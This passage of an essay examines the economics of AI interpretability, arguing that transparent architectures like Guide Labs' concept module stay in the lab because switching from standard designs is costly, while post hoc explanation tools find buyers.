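Customers could have more influence. The Air Force study suggests that the prospect of a large buyer can draw in private investment. Guide Labs' investors presumably expect someone to pay for a model that is easier to audit, but their $9 million is not evidence of sales. A bank that wants to know why its model rejected a loan application may be satisfied with a post hoc explanation, even if it would prefer a readable model at the same price and quality.

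The explanation that best fits the evidence is that moving away from standard designs is expensive. Anthropic can add a sparse autoencoder to a finished model and keep selling it. To adopt Guide Labs' approach, it would have to label vast amounts of text, train a new model and persuade customers that the result was at least as good. This would explain why explanation tools found users whether a cancer charity or an AI company had paid for them, while transparent architectures have stayed in the laboratory.

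The cost may also be falling. Guide Labs' concept module adds little to the cost of computing, and its concept labels could be reused for later models. If customers pay for its planned larger model, cost will look less like a permanent barrier, and grant makers will have a stronger case for funding early versions of other designs.
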